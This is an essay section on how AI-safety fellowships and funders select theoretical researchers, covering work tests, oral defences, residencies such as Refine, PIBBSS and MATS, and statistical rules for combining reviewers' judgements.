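### How Dovetail chooses its fellows

Dovetail (2026), funded by ARIA, uses a shorter procedure to choose people for a ten-week fellowship in agent foundations. It wanted to add about four to six people based in the UK, from strong undergraduates to researchers with doctorates. The work is entirely mathematical, and one of its main areas is dynamical systems, so the mathematician would have suited it well if she lived in the UK.

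1. The candidate fills in a form. Dovetail encourages people who are unsure to apply.
2. She has a conversational interview of 20 minutes.
3. In a second interview, lasting an hour, she and Dovetail discuss their research interests in more detail and come up with some possible projects.
4. She then reads and thinks about these ideas for roughly 6 to 10 hours and writes a fuller proposal, for which Dovetail pays £200.
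5. Dovetail reads the proposal and decides whether to offer her the fellowship.

The payment comes to between £20 and £33 an hour, close to the fellowship's own rate of £30. Paying candidates is fair, and it keeps people who couldn't afford to work for nothing in the process. Dovetail expected the process to take two weeks from the first interview to the start of the job.

The proposal comes close to testing the skill Dovetail needs. Dovetail calls many of its ideas "pre-mathematical" because somebody first has to find the right formal terms for them. A candidate who turns a loose idea from an hour's conversation into a precise question has already done a small piece of the research. She has also had some say in the topic, so the proposal, unlike ARC's contest or a set of puzzles, shows a little about how she chooses problems.

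The main weakness is that Dovetail helped devise the project, so some of what it likes in the result may be its own idea. Someone should note during the interview who suggested what. The exercise is also too short to show research progress, since Dovetail finds that people take about six weeks to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. Dovetail uses the exercise to learn whether it would work well with the candidate, which is the right question before ten weeks of frequent meetings but matters less before three years of independent work.

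### When an AI system can do the take-home test

All these tests assume that a good written answer comes from a good thinker. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not yet released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautioned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

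A candidate couldn't have used that particular model, but a funder designing a test now should assume that candidates will soon have something similar. Puzzles with definite answers are the most vulnerable to AI help, but research proposals are hardly safer, because an AI system can produce several pages of plausible definitions in minutes. ELK no longer works as a test, because ARC has published the main families of proposals and the counterexample to each.

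A good proof used to show that a candidate understood the problem and could do the mathematics, but it may no longer show either. If candidates can get proofs from AI, assessors should give more weight to how they chose their definitions and whether they notice flaws in those definitions.

The simplest remedy is an oral defence, in which the candidate hands in her work and then discusses it for 45 minutes with two people who have read it. Anyone who understands her own definition can say why she rejected the obvious alternative and what would happen if one assumption changed. The defence should be a structured interview, with the main questions and the scoring fixed in advance. Otherwise it can easily become an open conversation, which predicts little. The defence takes assessors' time. It can also be unfair to people who are nervous or speaking a second language, so candidates should be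 free to pause, write and use a whiteboard.

Dovetail's published procedure ends when the staff have read the proposal. Half an hour of questions afterwards would improve it with little extra work, and would also show which parts of a jointly planned project the candidate had thought through herself.

In a live test, the candidate solves a new problem while somebody watches. If she does this in person, the funder knows the ideas are hers, but it can't be as sure over a video call. Live tests also reward speed, so a theorist who does her best thinking on long walks may look slow. An hour of live work is useful for checking whether a candidate can follow an argument and find flaws in it, but it is a poor test of whether she can invent a concept.

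The third possibility is to let candidates use any AI system they like. Grantees will use these systems in their research anyway, and ARC has tentatively invited interest from engineers who would use AI to automate parts of its research. Allowing AI also removes the advantage that a ban gives to people who secretly break it. But the score then depends partly on the software, and a candidate who can pay for a better model gets a better score. The funder should therefore give everyone access to the same system and set a task that the system does badly without guidance.

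There is no good evidence yet about which remedy works best. Sackett and colleagues re-analysed studies that predate these tools, and wrote in 2023 that they were still waiting for evidence on newer, AI-based assessment methods. For now, the most sensible choice seems to be to allow candidates to use AI openly in the written part and to hold an oral defence afterwards. A ban on using AI at home is hard to enforce and would put honest candidates at a disadvantage.

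### A test about the definition of a goal

The following test would suit the mathematician and people like her. It needs no knowledge of alignment. The candidate gets £200 for about six hours of work within a week, an account with a good AI system, and half an hour with a member of staff to ask anything she likes about the task. She receives this definition:

*A system has a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next one. A set of states G is a goal of the system if (a) once the system is in G it stays there, and (b) whenever a small push moves it out of G, it eventually returns.*

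She then writes at most three pages.

1. Describe a system that fits the definition but doesn't seem to have a goal, and one that seems to have a goal but doesn't fit.
2. Change the definition to deal with at least one of these problems.
3. Give the best objection you can find to your new definition.
4. List the ideas you tried and dropped, with a sentence on why. Say what the AI system contributed.

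A marble in a bowl is the easy answer to the first part. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but few people would say it wants to be there. A sharper candidate may notice that the set of *all* states always counts as a goal, because nothing can push the system out of it. In the other direction, a chess program forced into one terrible move may lose without ever recovering, although winning is its most plausible goal.

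She might repair the definition by requiring the system to reach G by a different route when something blocks the usual one. This excludes the marble, which stops at a barrier, but it still includes a river, which takes a new route to the sea when a landslide blocks its bed. A candidate who thinks of the river herself, and says what she would give up to exclude it, is doing on a small scale what the research requires.

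In the defence, two assessors first ask the candidate to explain one of the ideas she dropped. Then they give her a new case, the same one for every candidate, in which a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room at that temperature until somebody disconnects it from the boiler. They ask whether the thermostat still has a goal under her definition, and whether it should. The original definition depends only on what the system does, so the disconnected thermostat has lost its goal, even though its setting hasn't changed. Either answer can be reasonable, so the assessors should score her reasoning.

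| | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (written) | No working counterexample | One that works, such as the marble | Working examples in both directions, with the condition that each one exposes |
| Repairing the definition (written) | Adds an exception for her own example | Adds a general condition that removes one flaw | Also explains why the condition has something to do with goals |
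| Criticising the repair (written) | Finds nothing wrong, or only quibbles | Finds a real problem but not its cause | Finds a serious problem and says what fixing it would cost |
| Explaining a dropped idea (oral) | Can't say why she dropped it | Gives a reason, but only after prompting | Shows where it failed and what she learned from it |
| The thermostat (oral) | Repeats her written answer | Applies her definition correctly with some help | Applies it unaided and sees what the case implies for it |

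Assessors can use 1 and 3 for answers in between. They should read the written part without the candidate's name, and write down their scores separately before discussing them. Reading and interviewing would take the two assessors about two and a half hours in total per candidate.

Before using the test, the funder should try it on two or three working theorists. It should also have the AI system answer the written part several times without help, and mix those answers with some human ones for the assessors to score. Suppose the system averages 9 out of 12, and two candidates each get 14 out of 20. One has 12 for the written part and 2 for the defence, while the other has 7 for each. The funder has good reason to prefer the second candidate, because the first may have added little to what the machine produced. If the system alone gets 12, the written part no longer shows what a candidate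 can do, and the funder needs a new problem.

A poor result could just mean that the problem didn't suit her, so a funder with doubts about a promising candidate can offer another test on a different question. If each test has a validity of 0.33 and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other, the validity of their average is

0.33 × √(2 / (1 + 0.5)) ≈ 0.38

This is a modest gain for another £200 and another week, so it makes most sense for candidates near the borderline.

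## Using residencies and trial periods

In a residency, the candidate works for weeks on a question that is at least partly her own, and other people see what she does when the work goes badly. A second test is cheaper, but like the first, it lasts a few hours and uses a problem the funder chose.

Suppose the mathematician arrives with the idea that a system's goal is whatever quantity it reduces over time. In the second week, another resident points out that a cup of hot coffee reduces the difference between its temperature and the room's, so by her definition the coffee has the goal of cooling. A test would end around this point, with a score for her reply, but the host of a residency also sees how she works on the problem over the next month. She may add exceptions for coffee and then batteries until the definition fits only her own examples, or she may notice that the trouble comes from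 looking only at where a system ends up, and start again from what happens inside it.

During a residency, an observer can learn which questions a researcher picks when nobody sets one, how she takes criticism from people she will keep seeing, and how long she holds on to a bad idea. A funder who pays for three years without milestones is relying on these habits.

### Selecting, training and introducing people

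Most residencies select researchers, train them and introduce them to funders, and these jobs conflict. A host who wants to know how a researcher works alone should leave her alone when she is stuck, a teacher should help her, and anyone presenting her to a funder has to make her look good. Six weeks of a mentor's help will improve a research proposal but also make it harder to tell what the applicant could have written herself.

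Residents benefit a lot from the introductions. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that many alumni have succeeded partly because they left with references from top researchers. Funders who receive such a reference should question the mentor as they would any other referrer, since the mentor has spent three months trying to help the candidate succeed.

### Refine

Refine, which ran from August to October 2022, was an attempt to produce independent theorists. Its founder, Adam Shimi, ran it at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He wanted more researchers with radically different agendas of their own, as Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy have, rather than more people working on existing agendas. He published an unusually blunt account of how it went.

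Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains why Shimi thought the field produced so few different approaches. Newcomers usually learned from an established researcher and adopted that researcher's view of the problem. Some people believed, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they first had to read all the earlier literature or master machine learning. Anyone who started alone got almost no feedback.

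Refine therefore had no specialist mentors. Shimi acted as a generalist who would look for the value and the faults in almost any approach. He selected first for relentless resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas and ways of framing a problem, and last for understanding of alignment. Of the five people he chose, two had already engaged deeply with the field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

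The first two weeks went to reading and debate about the history and philosophy of science and about how people can make progress on alignment. For the other ten weeks, participants repeated a cycle:

1. The participant comes up with an idea and explores it.
2. She and Shimi discuss what it assumes, what is interesting about it and where it fails.
3. They close the idea if it is irrelevant, can wait, or offers no clear way forward. Otherwise it stays open.
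4. She writes up a closed idea and starts in a new direction. With an open one, she follows the questions that the discussion raised.

This cycle would suit an observer well, because every closed idea leaves a document. Shimi chose not to treat it as an assessment because he thought constant judgement wears people down. He planned to evaluate participants when he selected them and again afterwards, and to focus only on helping them in between. Five established researchers, including Hubinger, Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to look at some of the results.

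A few weeks after Refine ended, Shimi gave the programme 0 out of 5 on its original aim in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow rather than doing the research). The last wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

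Shimi first blamed the advertising. He had used websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways and unlikely to include a linguist or sociologist. He also thought he should have selected much harder for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could bear the emotional and material strain of working independently, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve. Finally, he thought he had spent too much of the programme on a few concepts and on feedback, and that participants first needed structured exercises, early practice at finding flaws in accounts of alignment, and a quick overview of the field.

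If 60% of applicants had each of the four traits, and the traits were independent, only about 13% would have all four. Refine would then have needed nearly 40 applicants to fill five places with people who had all four, even without also selecting for unusual ideas. The narrow advertising was therefore part of the reason selection was weak.

The programme did better at training and introductions. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had already been working on it and other researchers were critical. Participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, where researchers share their work, and met many people in the field. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. One of them, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped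 create a course for mathematicians, which Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) made public in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*. Refine's target did not count this kind of contribution to the field.

Shimi's count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each of the five participants had a one in five chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them did. Shimi also counted within weeks of the three-month programme, when even participants who would later succeed might have had little to show.

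Shimi also came to doubt the aim of producing new researchers, because it left them to work out what solving alignment requires, and he thought he had a promising way to work on that question himself. He also thought he was worse at field-building than nearly everyone he knew who did it. These were good reasons for him to stop, but they apply less to a funder, who can't do the research and has to choose people who will. Shimi said MATS and PIBBSS now covered much of what Refine had offered. The main thing he didn't expect MATS to provide was contact with very different kinds of people, which he thought PIBBSS might.

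### The PIBBSS and Iliad residency and what followed it

In January and February 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad ran a six-week residency in London, mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* lists 35 possible directions. Some were well developed and might involve joining an existing team, while others were left for the resident to develop. One of the open directions, "From Atoms to Agents", sounds close to the mathematician's question.

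Residents worked with a mentor and were supposed to finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of funding. A resident can realistically write a proposal in six weeks, and a funder can use it. But it only shows a plan, and the mentor has helped write it. A funder could learn more by also asking for the resident's first draft and a page on what changed and why.

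The help with applications is useful only if there are funders to apply to. UK AISI, one of the four funders PIBBSS named as examples, has since closed the Alignment Project.

Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* describes how the pilot then became two programmes. The Intensive is a taught course of about a month, and the Fellowship is about three months of mentored research. This separates much of the training from the research. It also makes selection fairer, because prior knowledge of alignment matters less among people who have taken the same course.

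The first Intensive, in April 2026, had 16 participants, chosen from 40 applicants. Iliad looked mainly for mathematical expertise, along with research experience, general competence and motivation. The course covered 20 modules, one a day from ten until six, through lectures, exercises, coding and discussion. The course shows how fast participants learn and argue, much as a good exam would, but leaves them little time to pursue questions of their own. Iliad admitted that the teaching was uneven, so a student's poor week may be due more to the lecturer than to the student's ability.

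Iliad says that excellent work in the Intensive can lead to a place in the Fellowship, but the timetable doesn't always allow this. For the Fellowship that began on 7 September, *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* set a deadline of 27 July, two weeks before the August course started, so only the earlier courses could inform an application. Iliad (2026) has since added three Fellowship cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, starting between October and December. The Fellowship is twice as long as the residency, but according to the listings site Opportunity Desk, it is still meant to produce a research proposal.

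### From a PIBBSS fellowship to CORAL

PIBBSS also runs a broader fellowship for people from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and dynamical systems. For the cohort that starts in Cape Town in November 2026, PIBBSS (2026) asks for a written application and then holds up to three rounds of interviews. Applicants don't need a mentor when they apply, because they find one and develop a project during the interviews.

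Vanessa Kosoy, a mentor in the summer 2026 fellowship, offered a more direct route into a job. She told applicants that, if funding and other circumstances allowed, exceptional fellows might later get a paid research fellowship at CORAL, a group that works on her learning-theoretic agenda. Applicants needed experience proving original, non-trivial theorems. Each fellow would choose a project from her list, which would typically involve explaining an existing idea more rigorously and perhaps proving some basic results about it.

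This is a good trial for the job, since the fellow does the work that CORAL would pay her to do, and Kosoy can judge it in detail. It would also show whether the mathematician can make someone else's vague idea precise, but it would show much less about which problems she would choose. Another funder therefore shouldn't treat an offer from CORAL, or the lack of one, as a judgment of her own research question.

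### How MATS selects and extends

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) pays fellows $19,200 for 12 weeks and covers housing and travel. Kidd calls its selection process a "chain of trust", in which expert advisers help choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. For one summer programme, 275 people applied to be mentors, 30 advisers reviewed the applications, and MATS rejected about 80% of them.

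According to MATS, its applicants for empirical work first take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, while those in other tracks, including theory, go straight to questions set by the mentors. A theorist with an unusual research question therefore depends on finding a mentor who will take it on.

Fellows usually write a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium. They can then apply for another 6 or 12 months. According to MATS (2026), the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work, in which reviewers and fellows don't know each other's names. Using both is sensible because the reviewers see only the work, without the mentor's knowledge of the person.

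The extension decision doesn't filter much, though. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives a recent acceptance rate of about 80% of those who apply. If half of the applicants deserve an extension and the reviewers accept all of them, only five in eight of the people accepted will deserve it, so acceptance raises a funder's confidence from 50% to 63% at most. A refusal would be much stronger evidence. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship, accepted about 90% in its last cohort, so an extension there is even weaker evidence than one from MATS.

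An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* told fellows to find their own money for the extension, which meant persuading a funder outside the programme. MATS now arranges the money, which spares fellows a distracting search in the middle of their research but removes this additional check.

| Programme | Length | Main basis for selection | What the host can observe | Who decides what comes next |
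|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine (2022) | 3 months | Resourcefulness, then unusual ideas | Which ideas she closes and why | Outside funders and employers |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | 6 weeks | Research experience in a mathematical field | A proposal taking shape | Outside funders |
| Iliad Intensive | 3 to 4 weeks | Mathematical strength | Speed of learning, quality of argument | Iliad, for a Fellowship place |
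| Iliad Fellowship | 11 to 14 weeks | Mathematical strength | Mentored research and a proposal | Probably outside funders |
| PIBBSS fellowship with Kosoy | About 3 months | Original theorems | A rigorous account of an existing idea | CORAL, if it has the money |
| MATS | 12 weeks | Mentors' judgement | A research plan, a presentation and weekly work | MATS, using the mentor's endorsement and blind review |

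### What to record when there is no result

Dovetail finds that big results in agent foundations seem to take longer than ten weeks, and its fellows spend about six of those weeks getting up to speed, so it asks fellows for a write-up of some kind. It expected the group of fellows who stayed a year to produce something roughly every quarter.

Accounts of finished programmes suggest that a funder that counted papers after ten weeks would mostly select people who don't do theory. The main visible results of one Dovetail fellowship were a website and forum posts, many of them explaining existing ideas. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship describes one fellow's framework for looking for consciousness in language models, with proposed experiments, and another's study of cultural evolution among such models, which a conference accepted as an extended abstract. By contrast, Anthropic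 reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowships, much of it experimental.

The observer should record decisions instead. For each question, she can note who suggested it, what the resident expected to find, the best objection anyone raised, and what the resident did about it. An invented record for the mathematician might look like this:

| Weeks | Question | Objection | What she did |
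|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Is a goal a quantity that the system drives down? (her own) | Cooling coffee, from another resident | Tried one repair, dropped the idea after four days and wrote a page on why |
| 3–6 | Must some part of the system track how far it is from the goal? (her own, after the coffee) | A thermometer tracks temperature but wants nothing, from her mentor | Required that the tracking part also change what the system does |
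| 7–10 | Could an outsider find that part without knowing how the system works? (suggested by her mentor) | Two different parts may fit equally well, which she found herself | Built a small example and could not yet say which part to prefer |

She proved nothing in ten weeks, but a funder can see that she gave up a bad idea quickly, that her second question came from the failure of the first, and that she found the last difficulty without help. Her final write-up might have looked more finished if she had spent all ten weeks defending the first definition.

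The record covers only three questions, and a resident who knows that observers like to see ideas dropped can learn to do it for show. Giving up quickly is also sometimes wrong, since a good idea may need months of repair. Her written reasons for dropping an idea matter more than how quickly she dropped it, and a theorist who has never met her should read them with her name removed.

### What a residency costs the people in it

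Most of these programmes require people to move. Iliad holds both of its programmes entirely in person and can't sponsor visas. MATS can support visas for Berkeley but not for London. Someone with young children or a teaching post may be unable to leave for three months, and the funder then learns nothing about her from the programme. Dovetail's fellowship allowed remote, half-time work, but only for people living in the UK.

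Kidd told Haimes that people in the main centres, such as London and the San Francisco Bay Area, hear a lot that nobody publishes, and that a three-month visit provides a large part of the benefit of living there. Haimes, who lives in Colorado and doesn't want to move, worried about people who care about the problem but can't get this support. A funder could instead pay for one week in person at the start and another at the end, with regular calls in between. The observer would see less, but could still keep the same record of questions and objections.

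Residents also feel pressure to please their hosts. At MATS, a fellow needs her mentor's endorsement to stay, and one of Kosoy's fellows may be working for her next employer. If a fellow decides in week five that her mentor's approach is mistaken, she has a strong reason to keep quiet, although a funder would most like to see how she handles that disagreement. Shimi's separation of helping from judging partly addresses this, but he filled both roles himself. It would be better if her weekly adviser supplied facts and someone else made the decision. The host should also tell residents at the start what it records, pay the full stipend whatever happens, and leave the first two weeks out of the record so that early confusion doesn't count against them.

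Residency stipends are small compared with a long grant. The PIBBSS and Iliad residency paid participants between $6,000 and $15,000. Preventing one bad three-year grant of $240,000 would cover 16 stipends of $15,000. Mentors' time is scarcer than money, so it makes sense to offer places only to people who have already done well on a test that takes less of that time.

### Telling selection from training

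MATS (2026) reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. It is tempting to credit the programme, but Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best people rather than those it would change most. Many of them would probably have done well anyway. The gap between fellows and rejected applicants has two parts:

gap = (fellows with the programme − fellows without it) + (fellows without it − rejected applicants)

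The first bracket is the effect of training and the second is the effect of selection. Both include how the fellows would have done without the programme, which nobody can observe. Suppose 80% of fellows and 30% of rejected applicants end up in the field. If 65% of the fellows would have done so without the programme, training accounts for 15 points of the 50-point gap and selection for the other 35.

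Comparing programmes doesn't show what participants would have done without them, because the programmes support different work. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd writes that PIBBSS mainly supports basic research, some of it with a low chance of success, while about half of the technical research at MATS is applied. Larger datasets don't solve the problem either. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of such programmes, but its author had no method yet for working out what they would have done otherwise.

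A lottery among borderline candidates would help. A programme could admit its clearest candidates as usual, draw lots among the borderline ones, and follow both the winners and the losers for several years. The results would apply only to borderline candidates, and the study would need about 140 of them in each group to reliably detect a rise from 65% to 80%. The April Intensive had 16 participants, so only a large programme such as MATS could run this study alone, and it would need several cohorts.

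A funder choosing between two graduates of the same programme does not need the lottery, because both had similar training. It needs the lottery's results when deciding whether to pay for the programme itself, and when comparing a graduate with someone who did not attend. The graduate's proposal will probably be clearer, since she has had three months of advice on it. Before concluding that she is the better researcher, the funder should give the other applicant a mentor and a few paid weeks, then compare how each responds to a serious objection.

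## Combining weak signals into a decision

After the references, the test and perhaps a residency, a funder has several weak pieces of evidence about a candidate. Arithmetic helps to show how strong they are together. Nobody has measured the necessary rates for theoretical researchers, so the numbers in the examples are invented.

### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose 200 people apply, and 10 of them (5%) would do valuable work if funded. A referrer endorses 60% of those 10 and 10% of the other 190. That makes 6 good candidates and 19 weak ones, so an endorsed applicant has a 24% chance of being good. This is well below 60% because there are so many weak candidates that even the small share who are endorsed outnumber the good ones.

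The calculation is easier with odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of good candidates endorsed ÷ share of weak candidates endorsed)

The odds start at 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. The ratio in brackets is 60% ÷ 10% = 6, so an endorsement raises the odds to 6 to 19, which is the same 24% chance. A second signal of the same quality multiplies the odds by 6 again, giving 36 to 19, a chance of about 65%. Multiplying again is correct only if the second signal is independent of the first, meaning that among equally good candidates, those with the first endorsement are no more likely than the others to get the second.

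An applicant with one endorsement and one refusal has a 12% chance of success, more than twice the original 5%. If a success is worth ten times what the grant costs, funding such applicants slightly more than breaks even on average. A funder that requires both endorsements gets grantees who are much more likely to succeed, but it rejects more than six of the ten good candidates.

The result also depends heavily on the 5%, which is a guess. If only 2% of applicants would do valuable work, one endorsement raises an applicant's chance to 11%, and two raise it to 42%.

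### When two opinions are really one

If the second referrer only repeats the first, he endorses everyone the first endorsed, good or weak, so his ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 24%. Partial copying is nearly as bad. If he repeats the first referrer half the time and judges for himself the other half, his endorsement raises the chance only to about 31%.

Repeated evidence can be hard to spot when it comes in different forms. For example, a mentor's letter and a fellowship extension that required the same mentor's endorsement largely reflect one person's opinion.

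The mathematician might have three signals. Her supervisor praises her, but he can't judge the field, so the funder gives his praise a ratio of 2. She does well on the work test, which gets a ratio of 3. A theorist who doesn't know her likes an anonymous piece of her writing, which gets 4. The product is 24, which raises her odds from 1 to 19 up to 24 to 19, a 56% chance. If each ratio should be half as large, her chance is only 14%. The funder can't tell which set of ratios is right, so it shouldn't treat the 56% as a measurement. The exercise is still useful because it shows which assumption matters and makes it harder to count the same opinion twice.

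### What better selection gains

A funder that ranks all its applicants can estimate how much better its choices are than a random draw:

average gain = validity × selection intensity

The gain is measured in standard deviations of later performance. Selection intensity is how far the chosen group's average score lies above the average of all applicants, in standard deviations of the score. If scores follow a bell curve, selection intensity is about 1.75 when the funder takes the top 10% and 1.16 when it takes the top 30%.

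With a validity of 0.2, choosing the top tenth of applicants gains 0.35 standard deviations, so the average grantee performs about as well as an applicant at the 64th percentile. With a validity of 0.5, which is higher than estimates for any of the usual hiring methods, the gain is 0.88 standard deviations and the average grantee is at about the 81st percentile.

The difference matters more when a few people produce most of the value. Suppose the best 5% of applicants would produce 64% of everything the whole group could produce. This happens if the logarithm of value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If validity *r* is now the correlation with that logarithm, the top tenth by score would produce this share of the total:

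share = Φ(2*r* − 1.28)

Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Grantees account for 19% of the applicants' total value if the validity is 0.2, and 39% if it is 0.5. The average grantee is therefore worth 1.9 or 3.9 times the average applicant, respectively, so the higher validity roughly doubles what the funder gets for its money. But even then, 61% of the value is among the people the funder rejected. In a field like this, one false negative can lose more value than many false positives, which is the main argument for decision rules that allow for disagreement.

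### Averages, champions and single judges

Suppose five evaluators independently read all 200 applications from the earlier example. Each endorses 60% of the good candidates and 10% of the weak ones, as the referrer did. Each is also *strongly convinced* by 30% of the good ones and 1% of the weak ones.

| Rule | Good candidates funded, out of 10 | Weak candidates funded, out of 190 | Chance that a grantee is good |
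|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides alone | 6.0 | 19.0 | 24% |
| At least three of the five endorse | 6.8 | 1.6 | 81% |
| All five endorse | 0.8 | almost none | nearly 100% |
| At least one endorses | 9.9 | 77.8 | 11% |
| At least one is strongly convinced | 8.3 | 9.3 | 47% |

The three-of-five rule works much like averaging a panel's scores. It produces few false positives because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. A single decision-maker produces more false positives and more false negatives, but she is quick and can explain her reasons. When the decision must be unanimous, almost all the errors are false negatives.

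The champion rule funds more good candidates than the panel does, but also many more weak ones. If the funder could afford only eight grants and drew them at random from the champions' choices, it would fund about four good candidates, while the panel would fund nearly seven. The rule also depends on evaluators being hard to convince. If each were strongly convinced by 3% of weak candidates instead of 1%, a grantee's chance of being good would fall from 47% to 24%.

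When every evaluator understands the candidates equally well, averaging is better value. The case for champions depends on some evaluators understanding a candidate better than others do. Suppose the mathematician is good, but only one of the five evaluators can follow her work and the other four react as they would to a weak candidate. The three-of-five rule then funds her about 3% of the time, and the champion rule about 33%. Conceptual research probably has many candidates like her, but it also has people who find champions because they are persuasive, even though they are wrong.

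### What happened at ARPA-E

The best evidence on individual discretion comes from ARPA-E, the US government's agency for ambitious energy research. Its programme directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms. They receive outside reviews of each proposal but don't have to follow them, and the agency's head nearly always accepts their recommendations. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%.

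Reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 5, and most proposals had two to four reviews. Judging roughly from the published averages, two reviewers' scores for the same proposal seem to have correlated at only about 0.2, so about half the variation in proposals' average scores came from which reviewers they got. Adding reviewers would help, but slowly. If one of these reviewers had a validity of 0.2, the average of three would have a validity of about 0.29, and the average of ten about 0.38.

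The directors often departed from the scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by average score. If the directors had ignored the scores, that share would have been about 69%. Each extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, less than half the effect it would have had under strict ranking.

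The directors also behaved much as a champion rule would predict. Between proposals with the same average score, they tended to choose the one on which reviewers disagreed more. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, this preference was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a high top score became stronger. When the researchers considered the highest and lowest scores together, the highest predicted selection and the lowest made almost no difference. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were also more likely to be selected than others with the same average. Scores for the applicants' qualifications had little or no relationship to selection, which is encouraging for newcomers, although people with weak qualifications may not have got as far as a full proposal.

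Goldstein and Kearney then asked whether the low-scoring projects had done worse. They found no significant difference on most measures of publications, patent applications, and commercial interest, such as private investment. Projects whose lowest score was low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but one such result among fifteen comparisons could easily be due to chance.

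The study shows that directors with discretion will back disputed ideas, with no obvious early drop in results, but it doesn't show that they chose better than the reviewers would have. The estimate for publications is compatible with low-scoring projects being anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to publish to 9 points more likely. Nobody followed the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, so those may have been better than the ones funded instead. The study also covers only about six years of outcomes, while the argument for taking risks depends on a few very large successes that may take decades.

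Evidence on whether reviewers' scores predict results is also mixed. Goldstein and Kearney describe a study by Li and Agha in which better review scores at the NIH were associated with more publications and citations. Fang and colleagues re-analysed the same grants and found that scores predicted performance only near the very top. Lauer and colleagues found no relationship at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size. All three studies covered only funded research, so they are better evidence about ranking good proposals than about rejecting bad ones.

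ARPA-E's method may also work poorly for theoretical research, because its directors could set technical targets, such as the cost of a battery, and continued to manage the projects they chose.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

A champion rule can be expensive because every evaluator can commit everybody's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, limits this by giving each evaluator influence over part of the budget. It calls its evaluators recommenders and its method the S-process, short for simulation process. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the steps:

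1. For each application, every recommender enters a marginal value function, which is an estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do.
2. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns allotting money. On his turn, a recommender's money goes wherever his function puts the highest value on the next dollar.
3. The recommenders discuss the results, vote on which disagreements to talk about first, and revise their numbers.
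4. The funders enter similar functions for how much they want to defer to each recommender. They can also adjust the final amounts.

Suppose six recommenders each control $200,000. One of them is convinced by the mathematician, and the other five give her nothing. He can direct up to $200,000 to her without persuading anyone, but giving her the full amount leaves nothing for his other choices and still doesn't cover the $240,000 she needs for three years. Under a simple champion rule, he could back her without giving up anything. This method produces fewer false negatives than averaging when opinions differ, and its false positives waste less money because one recommender's mistakes can use up only his share.

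The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an example. Twelve recommenders, split into three tracks, recommended $34.3 million. The fund also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's functions. PIBBSS got about $1 million from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the six in the Main Track, and nothing from the artificial recommender.

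A panel might still have given PIBBSS some money. The average recommender had only $3.6 million to allot, and recommenders usually value giving to an organisation less when it already has more money from another recommender. Nearly all of PIBBSS's award was also a promise to match outside donations, so the enthusiasts had not committed the whole sum unconditionally.

Several theorists had wider support. John Wentworth's research received $258,000, of which $120,000 came from the Freedom Track, $108,000 from the Main Track and $30,000 from the average recommender. But he was already well known in the field, so this is weak evidence about how a newcomer would do. Recommenders could also publicly disown a recommendation, as they did for two organisations in 2025, which lets critics record an objection without having a veto.

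The Survival and Flourishing Fund still uses the method. For 2026, it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and announce the results through the autumn. Applicants are guaranteed consideration only if they first win a smaller speculation grant, so an unknown theorist needs somebody's support before the recommenders have to look at her application.

### Drawing lots above a threshold

In a partial lottery, evaluators remove the applications they think are too weak and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have tried versions of this.

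A lottery discards whatever the evaluators know about the people above the threshold. Of the 25 applicants whom the first referrer endorsed, 6 are good. If the funder has money for ten and picks them by lottery, it gets 2.4 good people on average. If it pays for a second independent signal and ranks the 25 by it, it gets about four. A lottery held too early therefore funds more weak applicants and rejects more good ones. It does much less harm after the funder has used all its good evidence, because any further ranking would mostly reflect who happened to read which application.

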